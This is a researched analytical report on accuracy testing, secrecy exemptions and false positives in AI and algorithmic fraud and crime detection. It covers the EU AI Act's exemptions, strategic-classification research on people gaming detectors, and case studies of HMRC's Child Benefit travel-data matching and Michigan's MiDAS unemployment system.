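The European Commission says the high-risk requirements are meant to ensure that systems "perform accurately and as intended". An operator can meet that aim without publishing anything, so the need for secrecy can justify withholding test results from the public but doesn't justify skipping the tests.

But an agency that works in secret may also neglect testing. In 2021 Europol was developing seven machine-learning models to search more than 60 million message exchanges from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that police had hacked. That September, ten inspectors from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies' use of personal data, visited Europol's headquarters. Computer Weekly reports that they found almost no documents from the time of development about monitoring the models' training. They also found that Europol had not considered the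 risks of bias or statistical inaccuracy. Europol's analysts thought the risk of wrongly implicating someone was minimal, but they had little basis for that view if nobody had examined the models' accuracy. Europol could have checked it internally without revealing anything to criminals. It never used the models in its operations.

Europol's later purchase of NeoFace Watch, a face-recognition system made by NEC, shows why operators need to run their own tests. Europol supported its choice with two studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one of them, NIST said it had not used images from the internet or video surveillance, the kinds Europol would be searching. A related NIST report recorded error rates of up to 38% for NEC's algorithm on poorly lit photographs. NEC says its product came first in NIST's latest tests and raised no false alerts in a British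 trial under typical live conditions. Both sets of results can be correct, because accuracy depends on the images. The data protection supervisor asked Europol to run a six-month pilot to find an acceptable accuracy threshold. Europol could run the pilot on its own images and keep them confidential.

Tests still take time and money, and some arguments for exemptions rest on those costs rather than on secrecy.

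### Victims, delay and bank supervision

A rule that weakens the detection of fraud and crime harms victims, even if nobody can later identify which of them it harmed. The losses can be very large. *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* (Weidinger, 2026) cites an official admission that 36% of the money paid out under a US unemployment programme during the pandemic was improper, and adds that this understates taxpayers' losses. Improper payments include honest mistakes as well as fraud, but a government losing money on that scale has good reason to want better detection quickly.

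The argument is stronger still when the victims are children, because a child may remain with an abuser while a report waits to be processed. Since October 2023 Europol has used an AI model called EU Cares to forward reports of child sexual abuse material from a US clearing house to national police forces. The volume of reports had become too large for staff to handle manually, and by January 2025 the model had sent about 780,000 referrals.

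Victims also need the reports to be accurate. Europol recognised in its own assessment that the system could wrongly identify someone as owning or distributing abuse images, and the data protection supervisor said the agency had not fully assessed the risks of automation. German federal police, who receive the clearing house's reports directly, without Europol's model, found that 48% of the 205,728 reports they received in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. That figure is not an error rate for EU Cares, but it suggests how much of investigators' time poor leads can take up. Concern for victims is a good reason to give more weight to missed offences, and so to accept more false positives, but it does not justify leaving them uncounted.

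Police leaders also object to delay. Jürgen Ebner, Europol's deputy director, told Politico that data protection and fundamental rights assessments can delay the use of AI by up to eight months, according to Harici's *Europol seeks faster AI access to combat sophisticated criminals*. He said faster approval could make a difference when there is a "threat to life". However, the AI Act already lets police start using a high-risk system in urgent cases and request authorisation afterwards. Statewatch doubts that any existing AI system could deal with the emergencies this provision is meant for. If one can, a temporary waiver would be enough.

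Fraud detection has a more persistent problem with delay. A bank that needed a new assessment every time it retrained a model might have to keep using the outdated version. Article 43 of the Act addresses part of this problem by letting the provider of a system that continues to learn describe expected changes in its first assessment, so that those changes do not require another. An unexpected type of fraud might still call for a change that the provider had not described. That is a reason to allow quick updates with testing soon afterwards, but it does not justify exempting banks from testing altogether.

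Defenders of the bank exemption can also argue that banks already have supervisors, so a second set of rules would add paperwork without much benefit. Recital 58 of the European Union's AI Act gives this argument some support, because it deals with fraud detection in the same sentence as the systems that calculate how much capital banks and insurers must hold. Financial supervisors already examine those capital systems closely.

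If existing supervision were the reason for the exemption, though, it should also cover a bank's credit models, which the same supervisors oversee but which are high-risk under the Act. Insurers are supervised too, but have no such exemption. The law firm William Fry notes this difference in *High risk AI in financial services*, its commentary on the Commission's draft, but still considers the general approach "principled and proportionate". Bank supervisors also pay little attention to wrongful flags. A better way to avoid duplication would be to accept a bank's existing tests where they overlap with the Act's requirements, and require only what is missing.

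### National security and the limits of EU power

The argument for exempting national security is about who may make the rules. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. If the EU has no power over intelligence services, it cannot require them to test their software, however useful the tests would be.

This argument is weak where the exemption reaches further than the treaty, as it may do. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), legal researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that the EU's Court of Justice has limited the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. When a government requires private companies to take part in an area that EU law covers, EU law applies. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exemption conflicts with these rulings because it also covers private contractors. The court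 also distinguishes threats to national security, which must be serious and either present or foreseeable, from the general and permanent risk of crime. A provider can hardly know in advance which kind of threat its customers will use a system against.

Vogiatzoglou expects the exemption to have less practical effect than its wording suggests. A company that also sells its system to the police has to meet the Act's requirements anyway, and may not find it profitable to build a separate version for intelligence services.

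Even where the treaty applies, it determines only whether the EU can impose a duty. Governments can still require the same accuracy tests in national law. A government that decides against this needs another reason, such as secrecy or cost, and has to show that the reason applies to accuracy testing.

### How the exemptions came about

Police officials and national governments pushed for several of these exemptions. The fullest account of the police campaign is in Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure*, part of its 2025 study of AI in policing and border control. Statewatch openly opposes much of this technology, but its account draws on internal documents it obtained through public-access requests.

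In 2020 the heads of the national police units that work with Europol set up the European Clearing Board to help steer Europol's Innovation Lab. France and the Netherlands jointly led the board's Strategic Group on AI in 2023. The group met at least 19 times while EU institutions were working on the AI Act, and the Act was on all but one of the agendas. In spring 2022, while member states were negotiating the articles on policing, the group was preparing a two-page statement of the police position. Its March 2023 agenda listed the amendments that would affect police most, including one to remove the exceptions that allowed live face recognition.

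In a planning document, the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, a joint body of EU agencies hosted by Europol, credits the group with "important changes in the Council position". The Council represents the member states' governments. The changes concerned remote biometric identification, how the Act classifies systems, and whether police must publish which AI systems they use.

Statewatch says the documents are not enough to verify this claim. The Hub had repeatedly asked for more money and staff, so it had a reason to present police lobbying as effective. The Council did move in the direction the group wanted. eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes changes to give police more flexibility and to protect sensitive operational data, and Futurium's *Council of EU* notes an explicit exclusion for national security. But governments that shared the group's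 aims could have made these changes without its help.

The governments' own campaign is better documented. Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, examined more than 100 documents from closed meetings of member states' ambassadors and concluded that France had led the effort to weaken the Act. In November 2022 the French representative said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. A source in the European Parliament called the battle over this exemption "one of the toughest" and said Parliament had lost it.

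Spain's ambassador called predictive policing an important tool for effective police work. Denmark's ambassador said that a ban on emotion recognition should be proportionate and apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. France wanted police to be able to use signs of religious or political belief, such as a badge, to search for people who were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. It also warned that if the EU did not permit wider use of the technology, companies might move to regions where fundamental rights did not matter.

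European police chiefs publicly called for exemptions in May 2022, according to Statewatch. The same year, Europol officials urged the European Commission to ensure all police forces "can use AI tools for investigations", and Ebner has since stressed the drawbacks of delay. By contrast, civil-society groups called for legal limits on the use of AI by police, migration and national-security authorities in Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* (2023).

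Most of the official reasons are about how useful the technology is, who should control it, or where companies will invest. The Council's wish to keep operational data confidential comes closest to the argument that disclosure would help offenders. Confidentiality could justify keeping police register entries secret, but not shortening them.

Lobbying helps explain why lawmakers adopted an exemption, but it does not show that the exemption is wrong. Police officers may know more than legislators about how offenders adapt, so lawmakers have good reason to consult them. But organisations helped shape the rules that would bind them in meetings the public could not follow, which makes it harder to defend an exemption simply by saying that lawmakers weighed the arguments.

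An exemption's history can also be a poor guide to its merits. Police officials lobbied against having to disclose the systems they use, but keeping some of those details secret is relatively easy to defend. The bank exemption is much harder to defend, because it releases banks from the Act's accuracy tests, which they could carry out without telling fraudsters anything. The findings from Statewatch and Investigate Europe do not explain where the bank exemption came from, because they concentrate on policing, borders and national security.

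## Whether openness helps people evade detection

Disclosure helps offenders more when the detector measures facts about them that they can easily change than when it measures those they can barely change.

### A model of gaming

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming as a contest with two moves. A decision-maker publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people on the basis of certain features, such as their income or the number of loans they have had. Each person then decides whether to alter those features before the rule scores them. In simplified form, someone with features *x* chooses the features *x′* that maximise

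*v* × *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f*(*x′*) is 1 if the rule accepts a person with features *x′* and 0 if it rejects them, *v* is the value of acceptance to the person, and *c*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of changing features from *x* to *x′*, including any risk of punishment. People the rule would already accept don't change their features. The others make the change with the lowest *c* that gets them accepted, provided that *c* is less than *v*.

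The paper's example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success in class. Once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Suppose a bank's fraud detector flags any transfer of €10,000 or more, and a money launderer wants to move €18,000. Avoiding the flag is worth €1,000 to him, and sending two transfers of €9,000 instead costs him an extra €10 in fees and time. If he knows the limit, he gains €990 by splitting the money.

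Suppose a benefits office compares the wages claimants declare with the records employers send to the tax office. A claimant could gain €1,000 by hiding his wages, but to change the record he would have to bribe a payroll clerk, which might cost €3,000. He would lose €2,000, so he would leave the record alone even if the office published every detail of the check. He might work for cash to avoid creating a record, but he could think of that without reading the rule.

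Operators can also make evasion harder. If the bank adds up each customer's transfers over a month, the launderer has to wait longer or recruit other account holders.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, for one broad class of costs of gaming a rule, a decision-maker can learn a rule that works almost as well as any rule could against people who know it. This class includes cases such as filling a bookshelf, where each state has a fixed cost however a person reaches it. For costs in general, even finding a rule close to the best one is computationally intractable, assuming the P ≠ NP conjecture is true.

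The model makes strong assumptions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) points out that most work in the field still assumes that both sides have full information about the rule and the cost of changing each feature. It also notes that a rule designed to stop gaming can change how much gaming costs later. For example, launderers who have recruited a network of account holders to get around one limit can reuse that network to get around the next.

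### Four conditions for harm

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing something about a system adds seriously to the risk of harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The proxy is loose enough that people can change it without changing what the operator wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can alter in a way that improves their result.
3. The alteration is worth what it costs them.
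4. The alteration makes them look more deserving without making them so, and without correcting a mistake about them.

The table applies these conditions to four things that an operator might publish.

| Published fact | Loose proxy? | Can people change it? | Worth the cost? | Undeserved result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank flags transfers of €10,000 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The office checks wages against employers' records | Not very | Only with an employer's help | Rarely | Yes |
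| Younger applicants get higher risk scores | Yes | No | No | Yes, if they lie about their age |
| Blurred bank statements trigger a flag | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the applicant is honest |

Only the transfer limit clearly meets all four. An honest applicant who learns about the blurred statements will send a clearer copy, which corrects an error and saves the bank a wasted review. A forger might send a clearer forgery, but it would still have to pass the bank's other checks.

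People can also respond by complying with the law. A café owner who learns that the tax office compares card receipts with declared sales may start to declare all her sales. The office's model will then correctly flag her less often. In law enforcement, much of what looks like adaptation is people obeying the law, which is what the law is meant to achieve.

Whether people cheat or improve depends partly on how hard each is. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who compare the effort and likely effect of manipulating their features with those of a real improvement. In the model, if improving is hard enough, everyone who responds at all chooses manipulation. Moving the threshold changes who responds, but which option they choose depends on the relative effort and effects of the two. A tax office that made it easier to file an honest return might therefore reduce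 gaming more than one that hid its methods.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019) conclude in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, and that blanket warnings about disclosure are "over-blown". They add that nobody outside an organisation can game its choice of objective, training data or type of model. When a model combines many variables, outsiders may not be able to work out which combination of changes would help.

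Their argument is more convincing for loan or job applicants than for organised crime. An applicant usually has one chance, so all the effort of working out the system goes into a single attempt. A gang that spends €20,000 to find a weakness and uses it 1,000 times has paid €20 per fraud, so many more alterations become worthwhile. A gang might also benefit from a detailed description of the training data if it showed that the data contained no examples of a certain type of fraud. The four conditions still apply here, but an operator should test them against the most capable offenders it expects to face.

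### Why gaming matters

In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) take gaming more seriously. In their example, a person whose insurer rewards exercise is gaming the system if he straps his fitness tracker to his dog, but not if he takes up running.

They describe four kinds of gaming. People can avoid the system, as smugglers do when they choose roads without checkpoints. They can change their conduct, or falsify the information they supply, as tax evaders do when they understate their income. They can also flood the system with misleading data. In 2016 more than a million Facebook users said they were at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest in the United States, after a rumour that police were using Facebook to identify protesters.

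Gaming makes a proxy less accurate, and in extreme cases the results may become arbitrary. It can also be unfair, because it takes information, time and money, and wealthier and better-educated people tend to have more of all three. It can also disadvantage people who refuse to lie even when lying would be easy and legal. If a benefits office has a fixed number of investigators and skilled cheats learn to look ordinary, more of the people it flags will be honest people or clumsy cheats.

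An operator that cannot keep its methods secret may respond in ways that are worse for honest people. According to Bambauer and Zarsky, it can collect more data, make the model more complex, change it frequently, add randomness or rely on traits that people cannot easily change. Collecting more data means more surveillance, and a complex model is harder to explain. Relying on fixed traits prevents gaming, but an innocent person with the wrong traits can then do nothing about a high score.

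Bambauer and Zarsky see some value in letting people influence how others judge them. They do not rank that value against accuracy, and they do not conclude that secrecy is always better. Van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, goes further and proposes a speculative right to game insurance, health and welfare systems as a way to contest them. The proposal is most persuasive for someone who was misjudged because a system used a bad proxy. Cofone and Strandburg would call that person's response error correction. It is hard to see how the right could cover a gang that claims benefits under stolen names.

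### What secrecy does to accuracy

Secrecy can make a system less accurate, because people who don't know the rule will guess. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that designs its rule to withstand gaming by applicants who know it, but then keeps the rule secret. Applicants guess the rule from earlier decisions, such as those about their friends, and change their details to fit. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public.

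Small mistakes in these guesses can have large effects, because people make only as much effort as they think they need. If applicants believe the pass mark is 50 and it is really 52, everyone who did just enough to score 50 will fail.

The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a lending website, with simulated applicants who could change six features, such as the amount they asked for. An ordinary model got roughly 84% of cases right when applicants changed nothing, and the rule was about as accurate when applicants knew it. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and by about four when they had seen 4,096.

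Much of the harm fell on good borrowers. When applicants had little information, roughly half the creditworthy people whom the public rule would have approved were refused under the secret one. One simulated applicant qualified on her true details, but nearly all her contacts on the site had been refused. She guessed the rule wrongly from their cases, changed her details and was refused too. People with few contacts are likely to do worse under a secret rule because they have fewer cases to learn from.

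These results may not carry over to fraud detection. In the model, everyone whose result depends on secrecy would pass under a public rule and fail under a secret one. The price of opacity is therefore

(share of applicants who deserve to pass but fail because of secrecy) − (share who deserve to fail and do so because of secrecy)

If secrecy leads a lender to reject 100 more of every 1,000 applicants, and 70 of those 100 are creditworthy, the lender makes 70 new mistakes and avoids 30, so its error rate rises by four percentage points. If secrecy leads a fraud detector to flag 100 more of every 1,000 applicants, and 90 of those 100 are fraudsters, it makes ten new mistakes and avoids 90, so its error rate falls by eight points. Ghalme and colleagues themselves found cases in which the "price of opacity", the increase in error that secrecy causes, was negative.

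The second mix seems more likely for payment fraud, since most honest customers pay without thinking about the detector. The first is more plausible for benefits, where an anxious claimant may change a truthful answer because of a rumour about what triggers a check.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. Under Bourla's industry weighting of 13 to one, the ten honest people would count as much as 130 missed frauds. Secrecy would then do more harm than good, despite catching 90 fraudsters.

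A lender that knew how applicants would guess its rule could avoid the problem by designing the rule around their guesses. But a lender that hides its rule usually has no good way to find out what people believe about it.

### What honest people pay

An operator that publishes its rule can make the rule stricter to allow for gaming, but honest people then bear part of the burden. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a small example. Everyone with a score of 50 or more deserves to pass, but some people just below 50 can push their scores up, so the decision-maker raises the pass mark to 52. People who score 50 or 51 still deserve to pass, but they now have to go to the trouble of raising their scores to 52.

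*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost that people who deserve to pass must bear to do so. It shows that this burden always rises when an institution improves its accuracy by raising its threshold above the level that would be best without gaming. The proof assumes that it costs people more to appear more deserving, and nothing to appear less so.

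The burden can also be unequal. Milli and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the cut-off therefore put more of these Black borrowers below it, or further below it, and widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed a fixed cost for each extra point rather than measuring what borrowers spend.

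Being flagged by a fraud detector might mean a day's delay or a trip to find another document. Operators have a fair argument against disclosure, because if publishing a rule forces them to tighten it, honest people will face more of these problems. But operators of secret systems tighten their rules too, and honest people then have to clear themselves without knowing what would help.

Milli and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the institution accepts some gaming to avoid burdening honest people. After a disaster, for instance, an aid agency should not make its proof requirements so demanding that people in need give up. Since people learn about a rule gradually, an institution can also start with a lenient threshold and raise it over time.

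### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should need to stay secret. Security engineers still follow this principle. An army can't count on keeping a machine's design secret once thousands of soldiers use it, and experts who can study a design may find its flaws before an enemy does.

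Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers, writing that secrecy "is not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit records to a project that tried to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. Milli and colleagues mention romance novelists who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

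The principle applies only partly to statistical detectors. A fraud detector depends on a pattern in how offenders behave, and offenders can change that pattern once they know about it, whereas an enemy cannot change the mathematics or the number of possible keys that make a cipher strong.

A detector also has no equivalent of a cipher key that its operator can simply replace. Changing a cipher key makes the old one useless for reading new messages. But if the weights leak from a model that gives high scores to large night-time transfers to new accounts, a new model that the bank trains on the same data will probably rely on much the same pattern.

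Some parts of a detection system still work after they are made public. A benefits office can announce that it checks one claim in 50 at random, and no claimant can tell whether theirs will be chosen. Checking claims against employers' wage records works just as well when everyone knows about it. Features that an offender needs to commit the crime also remain useful for detection. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, assuming that a spammer loses money by removing certain features, such as a link to malicious software. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when they simulated only a little gaming and their estimates of the spammers' costs were partly wrong.

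An operator could therefore publish a system's purpose, data sources and overall error rates but keep its exact weights and thresholds secret. The tax official who spoke to Veale made a similar distinction, saying his agency would name the sectors it modelled but not the weights. Hardt and colleagues accept that some systems may need secrecy to work well. Even then, the operator should have other checks in place, because some of the information will probably get out.

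### What officials have seen

In interviews with researchers, officials worried about gaming, but few reported seeing it. Veale found that most of the concern among his 27 interviewees was "pre-emptive", and concluded that there was no good evidence of gaming by either outsiders or staff for systems of this kind. The interviews date from 2016, and his sample was not representative.

*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) gives a fuller account of the same interviews. A police contractor feared that a gang might send nine people through a passport application to look for loopholes, and then a tenth who could reliably get a passport. The danger is real, but secrecy about the model would not stop it, because the gang would learn from the decisions on its applications.

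Two people who worked on a child-abuse model for the same charity disagreed about how easy it would be to game. One thought it would be hard because the model linked information from several sources, such as schools. The other worried about tactics that families already used against human staff, such as turning professionals against each other or withholding consent at crucial moments. Families can use those tactics without knowing how the model works.

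In one case from the interviews, police in a large city used predictions of where crime would happen to send out patrols. In the first four weeks of the trial, the chance of a correct prediction "just tanked". The officer in charge said that patrols displaced and dispersed crime. Veale and colleagues could not tell whether criminals had reacted or officers had dealt with the easiest cases first. The team running the model began to update it every two or three weeks with data on where officers had been, and its accuracy started to recover by the third update. Criminals could have reacted to the patrols they saw on the street, whether or not the police published anything.

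Veale notes that the British and Dutch prison services disclosed the weights in their models for predicting reoffending, and that police in Durham, in northern England, presented figures on how much each variable mattered in theirs. Neither paper reports that people exploited this information. But such models often rely heavily on criminal records, which people cannot change, so these cases are weak evidence about payment fraud.

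There is little measured evidence that disclosure increases evasion. The studies by Ghalme, Milli and Hardt and their colleagues use real data about people but simulate how those people respond. Interviewees reported fears and a few incidents. None of this work compares the amount of evasion before and after an operator published its methods.

A benefits office could test whether openness helps people evade detection by publishing one detail of its checks in half the country and comparing the fraud rates in the two halves, using claims picked at random for review. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, it would need to review about 3,800 random claims in each half. DWP already reviews randomly chosen requests for advances, although perhaps not enough of them. The results would provide an estimate of an effect that is now only guessed at, although they would not settle the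 matter for other systems.

### Secrecy claims in court and Parliament

Without such measurements, courts have had to judge claims about gaming on the arguments alone. SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, is the clearest example. According to OpenGlobalRights, the law let public bodies share up to 17 broad categories of data, which a private foundation then analysed with a risk model. The responsible minister passed the names of people with high scores to the participating agencies. The government withheld the model, its risk indicators and the exact input data from both the court and the public.

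This secrecy made the case harder to decide. The Hague District Court (2020) noted that the two sides described SyRI very differently. The claimants called it a dragnet that used deep learning to search large numbers of people's files. The court also refused to hear the claims of two writers who had joined the case, because they had not shown a concrete connection between SyRI and their own data. Such a connection is hard to show when people are not told that the system has processed their records. The case went ahead because the court accepted claims from organisations acting for a wider group.

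Human Rights Watch (2020), which welcomed the ruling, reports that the authorities did not persuade the court that they had to hide how the model calculated risk. Judging by the four conditions, the government's fear of gaming may have been exaggerated, because a claimant cannot easily change a file that another agency holds. Some claimants might still have avoided creating a record, for example by not registering a new address.

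The case was about the right to private life, so the ruling doesn't show that disclosure would have been harmless. Privacy First, one of the plaintiffs, says that several cities, including Rotterdam, had stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, and that the government did not appeal. Because SyRI ended, nobody found out how benefit claimants would have behaved if they had known how the model worked.

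In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered trade secrecy rather than gaming. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people in this position can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The company might instead explain how much different personal data would have changed the result.

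Telling a customer that a higher income would have changed the result creates little risk of gaming if the company verifies incomes. An explanation based on information the company doesn't check could encourage customers to lie.

The judgment also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to such information if it would reveal a trade secret. It requires review by a regulator or court instead, which could also work for claims about gaming, although EU law gives governments more room to restrict access to prevent crime than to protect a company's business. Cofone and Strandburg give another reason to be wary of trade secrecy here. Competitors can normally take a product apart and learn how it works, which limits how long a secret lasts, but they may never be able to do this with a scoring system a company uses only internally.

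DWP has withheld details of its analysis of bias in the model for benefit advances, arguing that they could help fraudsters. That argument is harder to accept. Suppose the details showed that the model wrongly flags older claimants more often than younger ones. A claimant applying in his own name couldn't use that information, because he can't change his age, but a gang with a stock of stolen identities could apply in the names of younger people. That risk may justify withholding a detailed breakdown of the scores, but the gang would learn little from broad error rates for large groups about whether a particular application would succeed.

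DWP now publishes a fairness assessment of the model, but it still gives Parliament few figures. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). DWP replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and listed its other measures against fraud.

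The advances model sends requests to staff for review first, so the word "directly" means the reply can be accurate and still leave that model out. DWP supplied none of the rates Spencer asked for, and it did not claim that publishing them would help anyone commit fraud.

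## People wrongly flagged and what it costs them

Ben Spencer asked DWP for the share of referrals that officials uphold. This is a rough measure of precision, the share of flagged cases that are offences. Precision can be low even if a detector rarely flags an honest person, because honest people greatly outnumber offenders.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent (the base rate). A detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It correctly flags 9,000 claims and wrongly flags 49,500, so only about 15% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. If the base rate were 0.1%, that share would fall below 2%.

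| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 900 |
| False positives | 49,500 | 49,950 |
| Frauds missed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 1.8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. If *r* is the base rate, *t* the share of frauds that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, then

precision = *r* × *t* / (*r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

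When fraud is rare, precision depends mostly on *f*, the share of honest claims wrongly flagged. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that caught every fraud but wrongly flagged 5% of honest claims would have a precision of only 17%. One that caught about 90% of frauds but wrongly flagged 1% of honest claims would have a precision of 48%.

A second check can help a lot. If reviewers examined all 58,500 flagged claims and were as accurate as the detector, they would uphold the flags on 8,100 frauds and 2,475 honest claims, raising precision to 77%. But this works only if the reviewers make different mistakes from the detector, and a reviewer who relies on the same faulty record will usually repeat the error.

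### Who pays for each mistake

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the office can choose between three thresholds, the base rate is 1% and each missed fraud costs £1,000. The last three columns show the total harm from both kinds of error, for three values of the harm per wrongful flag.

| Threshold | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged | £20 per wrongful flag | £200 per wrongful flag | £1,000 per wrongful flag |
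|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,000 | 49,500 | £2.0m | £10.9m | £50.5m |
| Middle | 4,000 | 4,950 | £4.1m | £5.0m | £9.0m |
| Strict | 7,000 | 495 | £7.0m | £7.1m | £7.5m |
| No detector | 10,000 | 0 | £10.0m | £10.0m | £10.0m |

The loose threshold is best if a wrongful flag means a phone call that costs everyone involved £20. At £200 per wrongful flag, the middle threshold is best, and the loose one is worse than having no detector. At £1,000, which might be the harm to a family that loses several weeks' income, the strict threshold is best. A lower base rate of fraud also favours stricter thresholds. If only 0.1% of claims were fraudulent, even the middle threshold would do more harm than good at £200 per wrongful flag.

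The loss from a missed benefit fraud comes out of public money and may appear in the office's accounts. The claimant bears most of the harm of a wrongful flag, and the accounts may show only the staff time. An office that counts £20 of staff time and ignores £980 of harm to the claimant will choose the loose threshold and think it has done well, although the total harm is £50.5 million instead of £7.5 million.

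If a fraudulent payment goes undetected, the victim loses the money unless the bank has to refund it. In policing, a missed offender may go on to hurt someone else, while a wrongly arrested person loses their freedom and perhaps their job.

### Child Benefit and airline records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but some don't tell HMRC. In 2024 the department began comparing its list of claimants with airline passenger records held by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. This was data matching, with no machine learning. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

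HMRC first ran a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. After HMRC removed some irrelevant cases, such as people who had died, 4,183 matches remained. HMRC eventually found 2,245 (54%) of these claimants ineligible. They made up about 1.1% of the sample, close to the base rate in the example above. Precision was much higher than 15% because the matching wrongly flagged only about 1% of eligible claimants.

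HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where someone lived, because it records passengers' plans, including trips they cancel. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK. This check cleared 527 people before HMRC contacted them or stopped their payments. Of the 3,656 people whose payments HMRC suspended, 61% were ineligible.

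HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025 and had suspended payments to 23,794 people by the end of October. The experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It also sent everyone who had travelled to other European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The matching now covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the expansion began.

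Some people who lost their payments had cancelled a holiday, or had flown out and come home by ferry or train. Others lived in Northern Ireland and had returned through the Republic of Ireland, across a land border that the flight data did not cover. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the scheme were eligible, so HMRC had been wrong about 90% of them.

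By late July 2026, according to Marks, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of all the suspended claimants as eligible and about 9,300, or 39%, as ineligible. Neither total is exact. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left the country. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible.

Within weeks of the first complaints, HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check, which it used to restore 5,327 people's payments by mid-November. More than a third of the eligible claimants would therefore have kept their money if HMRC had run this check first. HMRC also apologised and paid the missing benefit in full. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each.

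HMRC estimates that the expanded scheme saved £60 million. Before the expansion, it had forecast savings of £14 for every £1 spent, a ratio that leaves out what claimants lost. The National Audit Office found that HMRC could not say how long eligible people had waited on average for their payments to resume.

Since March 2026, HMRC has checked payroll records and given people a month to reply before suspending payments. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases it had closed by late July involved ineligible claimants.

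### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began processing unemployment claims in 2013. It used fixed rules, which the state's unemployment agency called logic trees. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, issued by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit against two of the agency's contractors, calls MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence."

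1. MiDAS compared what employers said they had paid with what claimants had declared.
2. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people stopped checking once they had found work.
3. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If they did not reply, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said they had made an honest mistake.
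4. It demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it seized tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of the person's wages.

When an employer reported wages only for a whole quarter, the agency spread them evenly over the 13 weeks, which produced many false discrepancies. If a worker earned $1,300 a week for five weeks and then lost her job, she would correctly declare no wages for the other eight weeks, but the agency would count $500 for each, so she would appear to have hidden wages in all eight. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the findings the agency had reversed that year to this method, which the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed.

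Before MiDAS started, a contractor recommended that it only propose decisions for an examiner to review, and that the questionnaire warn people what would happen if they did not reply. The agency rejected both safeguards but adopted the same contractor's advice to spread wages in this way.

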